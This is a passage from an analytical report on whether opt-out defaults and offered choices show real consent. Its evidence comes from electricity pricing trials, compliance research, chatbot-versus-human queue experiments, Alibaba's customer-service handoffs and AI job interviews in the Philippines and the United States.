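| Average cut across everyone under the opt-in | 0.129 | 0.091 |
| Average cut across everyone under the opt-out | 0.305 | 0.130 |

To get 20 percent of invited households to opt in, the utility mailed each one two packs, hung notices on doors and ran a phone campaign for two months. Households under the opt-out got one pack and a reminder postcard. The utility had expected about half of them to leave, but fewer than 5 percent did.

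The opt-out raised enrolment almost fivefold, but it raised savings only 2.4 times on the critical-peak plan and 1.4 times on the daily-peak plan, because the extra households responded less to the prices. On the critical-peak plan, about 20 percent of households would join if asked and about 4 percent would leave if enrolled. The other 76 percent, whom Fowlie and colleagues call passive consumers, would do nothing in either case.

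Nobody can tell which of the households that stayed were passive, but their average response follows from the kind of calculation that gave the result for the bank's leavers. Willing joiners made up about 21 percent of the households on the critical-peak plan under the opt-out, and passive consumers made up 79 percent. Together they cut their use by 0.330 on average:

0.330 = 0.21 × 0.658 + 0.79 × *y*

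This gives *y* = 0.24, a little over a third of the joiners' cut. The calculation assumes that willing households respond equally whether they signed up or the utility enrolled them.

Passive consumers on this plan became more responsive over time. Their cut grew from 0.19 in the first summer to 0.31 in the second, while the joiners' cut shrank from 0.71 to 0.59. Evidently, people who ignored a letter about a price plan could still start responding to its prices later.

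### Why so many households did nothing

Fowlie and colleagues used each household's past consumption to estimate what it would gain or lose on a new plan without changing its habits. These estimates were almost unrelated to who joined and who stayed. Of the households that opted out of the critical-peak plan, 48 percent would have saved money by staying. If the trouble of switching had been all that held households back, those with the most to gain should still have switched more often than the rest.

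Procrastination doesn't explain the pattern well either. Invited households had a deadline, so those with the most to gain should have signed up before it, but they were barely more likely to do so than others. Inattention fits better, because customers had to work out how much electricity they used at different hours to value the critical-peak plan. Fowlie and colleagues estimate that an informed decision was worth $3 to $31 on average over the two years, so many people would sensibly skip that work.

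Customers may also have taken the default as a recommendation, since the utility was well regarded, and Fowlie and colleagues cannot rule this out. If so, staying would be a slightly stronger sign of trust in the utility, but it still wouldn't show that customers had looked at the plan and liked it.

The opt-in rate is no better a measure of what people want. Fowlie and colleagues describe a small trial in Los Alamos in which 64 percent of invited customers chose a time-varying price, but those customers had already volunteered for an experiment, and its organisers had insured them against losing money.

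### How far the Sacramento result generalises

The effect in Sacramento was unusually large. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation between the opt-out and opt-in groups. By the usual conversion, an effect of that size would have raised enrolment from 20 percent to about 46 percent. Enrolment actually rose to 96 percent, which corresponds to a *d* of about 2.5.

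Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) discusses a 2022 meta-analysis that pooled 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Maier and colleagues replied, also in 2022, that the evidence for an average effect disappeared once they corrected for publication bias.

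Replication Index disputes their correction, arguing that the statistical method behind it, RoBMA, can pull an estimate towards zero even when the effect is real. Replication Index also objects to the 0.43, because the studies behind it used such different methods, outcomes and people that their average can't predict what any one nudge will do. Even the same default might work on one online survey panel and fail on another. Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) examined this possibility by running the same experiments across several panels.

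Publication bias is a poor explanation for the Sacramento result, where the gap was 76 percentage points and the smallest group had more than 800 households. But a company can't assume its own default will have an effect that large.

### What an opt-out rate says about agreement

Suppose that the bank makes its chatbot the default and 96 percent of customers stay with it. That figure would be consistent with almost any level of real support for the chatbot. Sacramento's utility could also have reported 96 percent acceptance of its critical-peak plan, but only 20 percent wanted the plan enough to sign up for it.

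A chatbot is harder to overlook than a price plan. A customer who wants a person notices at once that she hasn't got one, so fewer people may stay through inattention. Inattention is a bigger problem with AI that works out of sight, such as software that transcribes her call or screens her loan application. If only 2 percent of customers opt out of that software, many of the other 98 percent may never have read the notice. People may also miss the notice when an employer schedules an AI interview unless the applicant objects, or when a contract treats silence as agreement to arbitration.

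The bank could learn more if, like the utility, it randomly gave some customers the opposite default. The difference in uptake rates would show what share of customers accept whichever default they are given.

### "But you are free to accept or to refuse"

Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, tested a reminder that people may say no. In a shopping mall, young helpers asked 80 strangers for coins for the bus, and told half of them, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Of the 40 who heard the plain request, 4 gave money, compared with 19 of the 40 who also heard the reminder. Those 19 also gave about twice as much, 7.05 francs against 3.25. The helpers then returned the money and explained the experiment.

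With so few people, the size of the effect was uncertain. The helpers also knew which version they were delivering, so they could have sounded friendlier with one. Later research found a smaller effect. According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Carpenter covered 42 studies with over 22,000 people and found that the reminder doubled the chance of a yes. *Does "chaining" always work towards compliance gaining?*, by Pascual, Salanova and colleagues, gives Carpenter's average as a correlation of 0.13. That is compatible with doubling, since a rise from 10 to 20 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. The rise in the mall corresponds to 0.41, about three times Carpenter's average.

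New experiments continued to find an effect. In *Free to Say No* (2017), people were more willing to fill in a survey or lend a stranger their phone if the request included "feel free to say no". Pascual and colleagues asked 2,204 passers-by in France, China, Tunisia and Moldova to donate to cancer charities, and found a correlation of 0.16 between being told they were free to refuse and donating.

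However, the donation experiments have a flaw that would favour the reminder. Pascual and colleagues excluded anyone who walked off before the end of the request. The reminder made the request longer, which gave reluctant people more time to leave and could have raised the share of donors among those who remained. In the one experiment that recorded people's reasons for refusing, refusers who had heard the plain request were the most likely to say they were in a hurry. Pascual and colleagues suggest that the other versions made this excuse less acceptable, but the same pattern would appear if hurried people had left before the longer requests ended.

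Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), including Pascual, who helped to introduce the technique, raise more general doubts in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*. Across 52 experiments they found an average effect of 0.44 on a scale similar to *d*. But they judged only seven studies to be at low risk of bias, and the average in those was 0.11, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that only 6 percent of all studies of the technique, including unpublished ones, would find a significant effect, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent if the technique did nothing. Since the interval runs up to 0.40, the better studies don't prove that the reminder is useless, but they leave its effect unknown.

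### Can an exit offer persuade people to stay?

If the reminder does work, a company could offer people a way out in order to keep them using its AI. The bank might find that more customers use the chatbot when its first message says they are free to ask for a person, and add the line for that reason. Pascual and Guéguen acknowledged this irony in the title of their 2002 follow-up, part of which *Correction* (2019), a notice about that paper, translates as "the paradox of a manipulating freedom".

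Whether this is manipulation depends on why the reminder works. Guéguen and Pascual offered four explanations. People may commit more readily to something they feel free to do, feel more responsible for helping, see their agreement as their own choice instead of a response to pressure, or feel guilty about refusing. Pascual and colleagues add that the reminder may reduce reactance, the irritation people can feel when a request seems like an order. If the reminder only removes irritation, a customer who stays with the chatbot may be doing what she would have wanted anyway. If it works through guilt, it makes her less free while telling her she is free. Guilt seems less likely with a chatbot than with a stranger in the street, and Fillon and colleagues found the technique works better face to face.

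Telling people that they may refuse doesn't necessarily make refusing easier. In two experiments, Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over for a search in another room. They told one group that refusing was allowed, and gave the other group words to refuse with, such as "I'd rather not". Students who got the words felt freer to say no (4.71 against 4.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and 4.83 against 4.51 in the second). Fewer of them handed over their phones (70 percent against 80 in the first, and 78 percent against 83 in the second), but this difference could be due to chance even with the experiments combined (p = 0.053).

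At least 80 percent of the students who were only told they could refuse still gave up their phones. In earlier studies with the same request, most people complied but said they would rather not have. A bank should therefore tell customers to "type AGENT for a person" rather than say they have the right to ask for one, because the first tells them what to do. Typing a word to a machine is also less awkward than refusing a researcher in person.

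### The defence of defaults, and its limits

Defenders of opt-outs point out that people keep the choice and that something has to happen to those who do nothing. Many people may also prefer the default, and the Sacramento experiment provides some evidence for this. In a survey afterwards, almost 90 percent of households on the new plans were satisfied with their prices, compared with 80 percent of the control group. Under either rule, fewer than 7 percent disagreed with the statement that they wanted to stay on their plan. Households on the critical-peak plan under the opt-out rule also paid about $4.50 less on an average summer bill of $114.

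The survey went only to households still on the plans, so it missed those that had left because they disliked them. Only 26 percent of the households that the utility enrolled by default replied, and those that did were more likely to have no opinion than households that had signed up. Even if every respondent had been delighted, their satisfaction would show only that the utility had picked a good default, not that the households had agreed to it. In Beauchamp and Faden's fuller sense of consent, a household that never opened the letter had not consented, because it had not authorised the enrolment.

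The defence also depends on who sets the default. Sacramento's utility designed its plans to bring in about the same revenue if customers didn't change their electricity use, and kept most changes in monthly bills under $10. Even so, Fowlie and colleagues estimate that the utility would gain a net $55 million from extending the critical-peak plan to all its residential customers for ten years under an opt-out, compared with $8 million under an opt-in. A bank that makes a chatbot the default saves on staff whether or not the chatbot serves customers well, and it keeps that saving when customers stay with the default out of inertia.

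Active choice, which requires people to say yes or no, avoids using their inertia either to enrol them or to keep them out. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) studied a US employer that required new staff to choose whether to join its retirement savings plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than under an opt-in, which means many people who don't sign up for something aren't rejecting it. An active choice also gives the company a better record of agreement, because each customer has at least pressed a button.

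The drawback of active choice is that everyone has to decide, including people with no reason to care. If the Sacramento utility had forced a choice between price plans, many customers would have guessed, and a guess isn't much better than silence as evidence of consent. The case for active choice is stronger at the start of a bank chat, where choosing takes one click and customers usually know whether they would rather talk to a person. It is weaker for AI that screens applications in the background, because few customers know enough about it to judge. The bank would also need to show waiting times on its two buttons, because a customer who picks the chatbot to avoid a 40-minute queue has told the bank little about what she thinks of chatbots.

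## Customers choosing between a chatbot and a queue for a person

Customers who see the waiting times for a chatbot and a person must choose between a chatbot that is quicker but may not answer their question and a person who is slower but probably will. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, by Evgeny Kagan, Maqbool Dada and Brett Hathaway, many participants preferred to wait for a person even when the chatbot would have been faster on average.

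### What customers remembered

Kagan and colleagues began with a survey of 400 people in the United States, about half of them in June 2022 and the rest in July 2023. They asked some to recall a recent contact with a chatbot and others to recall one with a live agent. Ranges in the table cover the two rounds.

| | Chatbot | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
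| Got the problem solved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Average satisfaction out of 5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

Respondents answered from memory, and the two groups may have had different problems. If people take their simpler questions to chatbots, the real difference in ability is larger than the table shows. The chatbots date from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of what the best AI agents can solve now.

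Only 27 percent of the chatbot users in the first round, and 39 percent in the second, said the company had offered a choice of formats, so most had not picked the chatbot over a person. Some of their dissatisfaction may have come from having no way out of the chatbot.

The second round also asked people why they preferred one format. Fifty-four percent cited live agents' ability to handle more complicated requests, while only 16 percent preferred agents because they like dealing with a human. Most of the demand for a person therefore seems to come from people who want their problem solved, which a better chatbot could also do.

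### The average and the bad case

In Kagan and colleagues' model, a customer who asks for a person joins a queue, and the person always solves her problem. A customer who picks the chatbot starts immediately but has to join the queue if it fails.

Suppose that getting help from a person takes 6 minutes in all, including the queue. The chatbot takes 1 minute and fails half the time, and a customer it fails then needs the full 6 minutes with a person. Her average time with the chatbot is:

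1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 minutes

Customers who ask for a person at the start spend 6 minutes. Those who start with the chatbot spend 4 minutes on average, but half of them finish in 1 minute and the other half take 7, a minute longer than if they had asked for a person at the start.

With these times, the chatbot is faster on average if it solves more than one problem in six. The chatbots in the survey solved a much larger share, but in both rounds more than half of their conversations lasted at least 3 minutes, rather than the 1 minute assumed here. A chatbot that takes 3 minutes and solves 42 percent of problems averages 3 + 0.58 × 6 = 6.5 minutes, compared with 6 minutes for a person, so a customer who skips it may be right that a person is faster.

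### Why people avoid a faster chatbot

Kagan and colleagues tested whether people avoid chatbots even when the chatbots are faster, and gave participants the relevant times and success rates. In the first experiment, 597 people each made 33 choices between a queue for a live agent and a chatbot that might fail. The researchers then drew three of those choices at random, and participants had to sit through them in real time before collecting their pay. The pay was fixed, so a slower choice made their wait longer without changing what they earned.

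The researchers varied the chatbot's success rate from 25 to 75 percent, along with how long it took and how long people had to wait if it failed. Participants chose the chatbot more often when it performed better. When it was faster on average, the share who chose it ranged from 30 to 90 percent, whereas everyone would have chosen it if they had wanted only to save time.

Kagan and colleagues call reluctance to use a service whose first stage may fail and pass the customer on to a second "gatekeeper aversion". They split it into two parts by changing what participants saw. Some participants chose between two unnamed services that looked identical. For others, the researchers also removed the uncertainty, so that the two-stage service always had both stages and took a known time. These participants could dislike only the interruption, but they still picked the two-stage service in about 4.4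 of every 11 choices, when saving time would have meant picking it in 5.5. The researchers call this part transfer aversion. Participants who also faced a chance of failure picked it even less often, which is risk aversion applied to waiting time.

Either preference can be reasonable. In the example above, a customer with 6 minutes before a meeting can count on finishing in time with a person, but has only an even chance with the chatbot. Being transferred from the chatbot to a person can also mean explaining everything again, although that did not happen in the experiment.

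### When distrust of algorithms adds to it

None of this requires people to distrust machines, and two pre-tests found no sign that they did. In one, 113 people spent 20 seconds with a simulated chatbot and 20 seconds with a simulated live agent, then chose one for another 40 seconds, and 56 chose the agent. In the other, 100 people chose between a service that started with a chatbot and one that started with a live agent, with the same chance of failure and the same wait afterwards. The chatbot service was chosen by 51 people and the agent service by 49.

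The pre-tests used a chatbot and an agent that were equally good, which is rare in practice. Kagan and colleagues conclude that people avoid chatbots mainly because of the poor service that usually comes with them. However, a test with about 100 people could easily miss a preference of several points in either direction.

In the main experiment, when waits were long, people were less likely to choose the chatbot if the two services were labelled "live agent" and "chatbot" than if they had no names. With short waits, the labels made no detectable difference. Kagan and colleagues suggest that distrust of algorithms amplifies gatekeeper aversion, because people have come to associate chatbots with being passed on to someone else. The evidence for this is thin, because the long-wait result had a p-value of 0.046 on a test for an effect in only one direction.

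A more realistic agent strengthened the effect. In an experiment with 177 people, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat window, and chatbot uptake was 7 points lower than with the simulated agent. In another version, participants held down a button while the agent served them but pressed a series of keys for the chatbot, and uptake fell by 10 points. This result is harder to interpret because holding a button may just be easier, and without labels, more people said it felt like dealing with a chatbot (42 percent) than with a human (31 percent).

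Raising the stakes by doubling all the times also lowered the chatbot's uptake, by 4.4 points on average. But the longer times averaged only 80 seconds in total, and participants had no problem of their own to solve, so the experiments can't show what someone with a fraudulent payment and a 40-minute queue would do.

### Showing the times and admitting failure

Kagan and colleagues tested two inexpensive ways to make people more willing to try the chatbot. One was to show the average total time for each option, which participants could already have worked out from the numbers on the screen. This raised chatbot uptake by up to 20 points when waits were long but made no detectable difference when they were short.

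An average time can mislead customers who care about the worst case. In the example, a bank could truthfully advertise "4 minutes with our assistant, 6 with a person", but half of the customers who chose the assistant on that basis would spend 7 minutes. Advertising "1 minute if the assistant can help, 7 if it can't" would let customers decide whether to take the risk, though it might persuade fewer of them to try the assistant.

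The other remedy was to have the chatbot tell participants when it had no solution. A comparison version always offered one, right or wrong. When waits were short, the share of participants choosing the chatbot was 5 to 10 percentage points higher with the version that disclosed its limits, in the choices where the chatbot was faster. When waits were long, disclosure made no detectable difference. It probably matters more outside the experiment, because a customer who doesn't realise that an answer is wrong has no reason to ask for a person.

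### Getting to a person faster after the chatbot fails

Participants were more willing to try the chatbot when the wait after a failure was shorter. From their choices, Kagan and colleagues estimated that time spent waiting for and talking to a person counted about 23 percent more after a failed chatbot than when people went straight to a person. In the example, the extra 6 minutes would feel like 7.4, so the chatbot's average would feel like 4.7 minutes instead of 4. Showing participants the average times reduced this extra weight to about 15 percent.

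They then used these estimates to simulate a call centre with a single queue, a chatbot that bluffed and no information about average times. Letting customers whose chatbot had failed wait 10 percent less than those who had gone straight to the queue cut staffing costs by 11.5 to 14.7 percent, because more people tried the chatbot first. Making the chatbot candid and telling customers the average times raised the saving to as much as 19.7 percent. Savings were largest when the chatbot solved half of the problems it was given and queues were moderate, because nearly everyone asks for a person when queues are very short and most people try the chatbot anyway when they are very long.

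No company has measured these savings. The simulation assumes that customers in queues of up to 200 seconds behave like participants who waited much less, and that staffing costs rise in proportion to capacity.

The priority queue also means a slightly longer wait for people who choose a person from the start. The simulation keeps the average wait the same, so shorter waits for some mean longer waits for others. With an average wait of 10 minutes and half the queue coming from the chatbot, those customers would wait about 9.5 minutes and the rest about 10.5. This small difference may be a fair reward for trying the chatbot, but a large one would penalise people for refusing the AI, which the Biden White House's blueprint said should not happen. Some laws now set time limits for reaching a person.

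A bank could instead put the customer in the queue as soon as she opens the chat. If the chatbot failed, she would have lost no time, as long as the queue was longer than the chat. She would still have to put up with the transfer. In the example, she would finish in 1 minute if the chatbot succeeded and 6 if it failed, or 3.5 on average. Kagan and colleagues did not test this design.

### What happens at the handoff

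Customers also care how the transfer happens. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed people about this for a later model of call centres. People preferred a "warm" transfer, in which the first agent explains the problem to the next one, even if it meant waiting longer than for a "cold" transfer, which puts them in the next queue without any context. Chatbots usually transfer people cold, which may explain part of the transfer aversion in real life. An AI agent could fix this fairly easily by writing a summary for the person taking over.

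The largest field study of handoffs is *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In August 2024, Alibaba gave an AI agent to a random group of customer service workers on Taobao, its shopping platform. The agent could handle some standard requests by itself, and the workers supervised it and took over when necessary. A control group handled all their chats themselves. The experiment covered 680,676 chats, of which about 6 percent were suitable for the AI.

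In the suitable chats, the AI shortened conversations by about 15 percent and lowered ratings by 0.41 points out of 5, but customers were not clearly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week. The workers' other chats, which did not involve the AI, became slightly faster and got slightly better ratings (up 0.09), apparently because the workers could pay more attention to them.

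The table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that only people handled. Wang and colleagues report changes in length on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts these changes into percentages.

| How the chat went | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software called a worker because the request was too hard | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
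| Software called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (may be chance) | −0.52 |

Workers rescued chats in which the AI had met a request it couldn't handle, although this took longer than if a person had been on the chat from the start. They did much worse when the software transferred a chat to them because the customer was upset. These transfers came late in the chat, and workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other transfers. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little hope of saving the conversation. The workers' pay for chats suitable for the AI also appears to have depended on how many they handled, not how well, so they had little reason to try harder.

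The table exaggerates the harm of late transfers. The software picked out customers who had become frustrated during the chat, but the comparison chats only had to start in a similar way, so they include contented customers as well as upset ones. Workers who stepped in unprompted may also have chosen chats they could still save. The evidence favours early handoffs, but it can't show how much better a given customer would have fared if a worker had taken over sooner.

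The software or a worker started the transfers in the table when a customer seemed to need help, rather than when she asked for it. A button would let her leave as soon as she saw that the AI had misunderstood her, which may be well before she is angry enough for the software to detect it.

A customer also has to realise that she has reached a person. *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Agents who received AI suggestions replied 22 percent faster. But when customers came to them from a failed chatbot, very fast replies made the customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies improved their mood. A message giving the agent's name and a summary of the problem might reassure customers without slowing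 the replies.

### Whether customers will try the chatbot again

Survey answers fit the idea that people object to the process more than to AI itself. In the Gartner survey of early 2026, 49 percent of customers said they would have used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if it had offered one, but only 7 percent had used one. Part of that gap must come from companies that had no chatbot to offer. Customers were also about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot. An outside tool can't see their accounts, but it doesn't keep them from reaching the company's staff.

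Gartner reports that people unwilling to deal with a company's AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds. Only 27 percent of customers said they would try a chatbot again after a negative experience. If customers behave as they say, a company that traps people in a poor chatbot will find it harder to get them to try a better one later.

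## Job applicants who could choose a human or an AI interviewer

In 2025 a recruitment firm in the Philippines let thousands of people applying for real jobs choose between a human interviewer and an AI, and 78 percent chose the AI. The AI only asked the questions, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. In the call-centre experiments, by contrast, many participants avoided the chatbot even when it was faster.

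### The experiment in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, which fills entry-level customer service jobs for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human interviewer and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

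A full interview lasted 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, such as work experience and willingness to work shifts. The AI, a voice agent called Anna, followed the same guide as the recruiters and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would review the interview and decide. Applicants then took a test of English and analytical skills, and a recruiter considered both the interview and the test.

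| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received 12 percent more offers. The comparison includes everyone in each group, so applicants who refused to talk to the AI are already counted against the AI group.

The AI may have done better because its interviews were more thorough. Half of them covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Recruiters also knew who had conducted each interview, and may have been more generous with those they had not conducted themselves. But if they had simply lowered their standards for the AI group, the people they hired from it would probably have left sooner. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60 percent of the AI group and 57 percent of the human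 group were still employed after a month.

Applicants liked the two kinds of interview about equally. When asked how likely they were to recommend the firm, they gave it 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the AI less natural, but fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3 percent) than after a human one (6.0 percent). Only 14 percent of the people invited to the survey completed it. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post at PSG as its chief AI economist.

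The results for applicants who had a choice come from the 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms*. The abstract of the 2026 revision (Jabarian and Henkel) describes only the two groups assigned to an AI or a human interviewer. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, also notes that the main estimates come from the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one or the other. The revision still finds 12 percent more offers after AI interviews, and adds that the workers hired after them were no less productive.

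### How the firm asked

| | On site | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a choice | 3,469 | 9,927 |
| Made a choice | 3,420 | 9,659 |
| Chose the AI | 2,370 (69%) | 7,885 (82%) |

Applicants made an active choice, so inertia can't explain the result as it did for the electricity customers in Sacramento. The way the firm asked may still have favoured the AI. Remote applicants received the offer with their interview invitation. If they didn't reply in time, the AI phoned them, explained the process and how it worked, and asked which interviewer they wanted. PSG did this because most applicants had met human recruiters but had never spoken to an AI voice agent. Some people therefore chose while talking to the AI, which could interview them whenever they liked.

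On site, a recruiter asked applicants whether they wanted a human or an AI interviewer. Applicants may have found it awkward to tell a recruiter that they would rather talk to a machine, or the recruiter may have nudged them towards the AI to avoid doing another interview. People who apply in person may also like dealing with people more than online applicants do. Any of these could contribute to the 12-point gap between the two settings, as could the AI's greater convenience for people at home.

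Convenience was probably a large part of the AI's appeal. Among remote applicants who eventually started a job, the median time from application to interview was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 with a human. The averages were further apart, at 0.6 and 1.9 days, because some people waited a long time for a recruiter. But the AI group then waited a median of 6.7 days for a decision, compared with 2.6 days for the human group, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. Applicants who picked the AI to save time may not have known about this delay.

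Attitudes to AI mattered less. Among survey respondents who expected AI to be good for them at work, 77 percent had chosen the AI interviewer, but so had 65 percent of those who expected it to be bad for them. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Jabarian did the research, lists perceived fairness and a more standardised interview as other possible reasons for choosing the AI. The experiment did not separate these reasons from convenience, which the firm could have done by offering some applicants a recruiter who was free immediately.

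The AI interview replaced the human one, and the next steps were the same whichever the applicant chose, whereas the call-centre chatbot might fail and send the customer to the queue. Someone who would never let an AI decide whether to hire her could still reasonably choose one to ask the questions, so the 78 percent figure is weak evidence of support for AI decisions.

PSG had little money at stake in whether applicants chose the human or the AI. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview there costs about $2.48 and an AI interview $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the supplier's price. In high-wage countries, they estimate that a human interview costs $6.37, which gives employers more reason to steer applicants towards the AI.

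### Applicants who had no choice

Among applicants assigned to the AI without a choice, 5 percent of interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to it. Far more of the lender's customers, 56 percent, hung up on its sales bot, but the applicants wanted a job.

The 5 percent refusal rate is also far below the 22 percent who picked a human when they had a choice. Because applicants were assigned to groups at random, roughly 22 percent of those assigned to the AI would presumably have preferred a human too, and most of them went ahead with the AI anyway. The 5 percent includes only people who said they objected, and others may have given up without saying so. Applicants were distracted or unresponsive in 12 percent of AI interviews and 7 percent of human ones. Even if that whole difference came from people who disliked the AI, about half of those who would have preferred a human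 still went along with it. An employer that looks only at refusals could easily underestimate how many applicants would prefer a human.

Having a choice improved applicants' chances of an offer only slightly, if at all. PSG made 6,319 offers in all, and subtracting those to the two assigned groups leaves 1,236 for the choice group. That is 9.2 percent of its applications, between the rates for the human group (8.7 percent) and the AI group (9.7 percent). If choosing had no effect of its own, a group that was 78 percent AI and 22 percent human should have received offers at a rate of about 9.5 percent. Allowing for chance, the effect of choosing could be anything from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 0.3.

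Having a choice also didn't make applicants more likely to accept job offers. Those who chose their interviewer accepted about 93 percent of offers, whether they chose the human or the AI, and the groups assigned an interviewer accepted 92 to 94 percent. Acceptance was already so high that it had little room to rise. The satisfaction ratings compare only the assigned groups, so they can't show whether having a choice made applicants happier.

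### Who chose the AI

People who chose the AI did slightly worse on the test than people who chose a human.

| | English test (out of 6) | Analytical test (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI | 3.14 | 47.5 |
| Assigned to the AI | 3.15 | 48.1 |
| Assigned to a human | 3.24 | 48.6 |
| Chose a human | 3.37 | 49.8 |

Jabarian and Henkel call this negative sorting into AI, meaning that weaker applicants tend to choose it. But applicants who chose the AI were almost indistinguishable from those assigned to it, as expected, since most applicants chose it. The minority who asked for a human were more distinctive. Good English speakers may have expected to make a better impression on a person.

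Applicants took the test after the interview, so an AI interview might have affected how hard they tried or which of them stayed long enough to take it. The comparison with the assigned groups avoids that problem because it compares people who had the same kind of interviewer. It also weakens the result, because three of the four differences stop being statistically significant after adjusting for applicants' characteristics and circumstances such as the job and recruiter.

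### When the choice counts as evidence

If weaker applicants are more likely to choose the AI, an employer can learn about applicants from the choice itself. Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi of Florida State University study this in *Choice as Signal*, using a model and data from the same experiment. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, applicants in the model pick the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. The consequences depend on whether the employer takes the choice into account and whether applicants know it does.

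An invented example shows why. An employer has 100 strong applicants and 100 weak ones, and cannot tell them apart. Its human interviewer would pass 80 strong applicants and 30 weak ones. Its AI interviewer is easier to fool, and would pass 70 strong applicants and 50 weak ones. The employer gains one point for each strong hire and loses one for each weak hire.

| | Strong applicants hired | Weak applicants hired | Employer's points |
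|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss picks the interviewer | 75 | 40 | 35 |
| Applicants choose, employer ignores the choice | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Employer uses the choice, applicants don't know | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Employer uses the choice, applicants know | 80 | 30 | 50 |

When the employer ignores the choice, strong applicants pick the human, weak ones pick the AI, and both groups are hired more often than under the coin toss. The employer does worse because it hires ten more weak applicants and only five more strong ones.

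In the next case, the employer notices that everyone who picked the AI is weak and rejects them all. The employer gains a great deal and strong applicants do as well as before. Weak applicants lose every job they would have got, because taking an option that looked like a favour revealed that they were weak.

Once applicants know how the employer interprets their choice, the weak ones all pick the human interviewer, because picking the AI guarantees rejection. The human passes 30 of them, fewer than the 40 who would have got jobs under the coin toss. The employer and the strong applicants end up slightly better off than if nobody had been given a choice. Jabarian and Reshidi's model produces the same winners and losers in all three cases.

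Real applicants sort themselves much less neatly. The gap in the Philippines was about a quarter of a point on a six-point English test, and recruiters already had the test scores, so they could have learned little more from the choice. Remote applicants were roughly in the first case, because recruiters could not see whether an applicant had chosen the AI or been assigned to it. The model predicts more hires in that case, but the choice group received no more offers than you would expect from its mix of interviewers.

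An applicant with a stammer who asks for a human interviewer may reveal something she would rather keep private, and she can't know how the employer will interpret it. The Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights said that people should not suffer for opting out, but that is hard to guarantee if the person making the hiring decision can see who did.

Chicago Booth suggests that policy may need to limit how employers use such data, or require arbitrary assignment to interviewers. A simpler protection is to hide the applicant's choice from whoever makes the hiring decision, as PSG did for its remote applicants. The employer loses in that case, so few employers have a reason to do it unless they have to. In Jabarian and Reshidi's simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. If every applicant has both interviews, employers can't draw conclusions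 from an applicant's choice, but applicants who object to the AI can't avoid it.

A way out of one employer's AI may also be worth less if every other employer uses a similar one. The three researchers are now using a Microsoft grant to study how employers compete in that situation, according to Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026).

### When applicants had to record an interview

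In the United States, far more applicants dropped out when an employer required an automated interview. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps.

| Next step | Applicants | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
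| Live interview on Zoom | 94 | 68% |
| Record answers to set questions | 2,535 | 40% |

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) attributes this 53 percent fall, from 85 to 40 percent, to a required "AI-evaluated interview". That description is misleading. Applicants recorded answers to five questions without any interviewer, human or AI. Avery and colleagues told about half of them that an AI would judge the recordings and the rest that people would. Telling applicants that an AI would judge them lowered completion by only 3 points, which could be chance, and asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6.

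The 53 percent also includes the effect of having to do any interview at all, because the comparison group only had to click a link. The live interview is a fairer comparison, and the recorded interview did 28 points worse than it. The live group had only 94 people, so the true gap could plausibly be from 18 to 38 points, which is large even at the low end.

Recorded interviews also put off applicants whom employers would want to keep. Among the most experienced tenth of applicants, 89 percent clicked the link but only 36 percent recorded an interview. Women were as likely as men to click the link, but 5 percentage points less likely to complete the recording.

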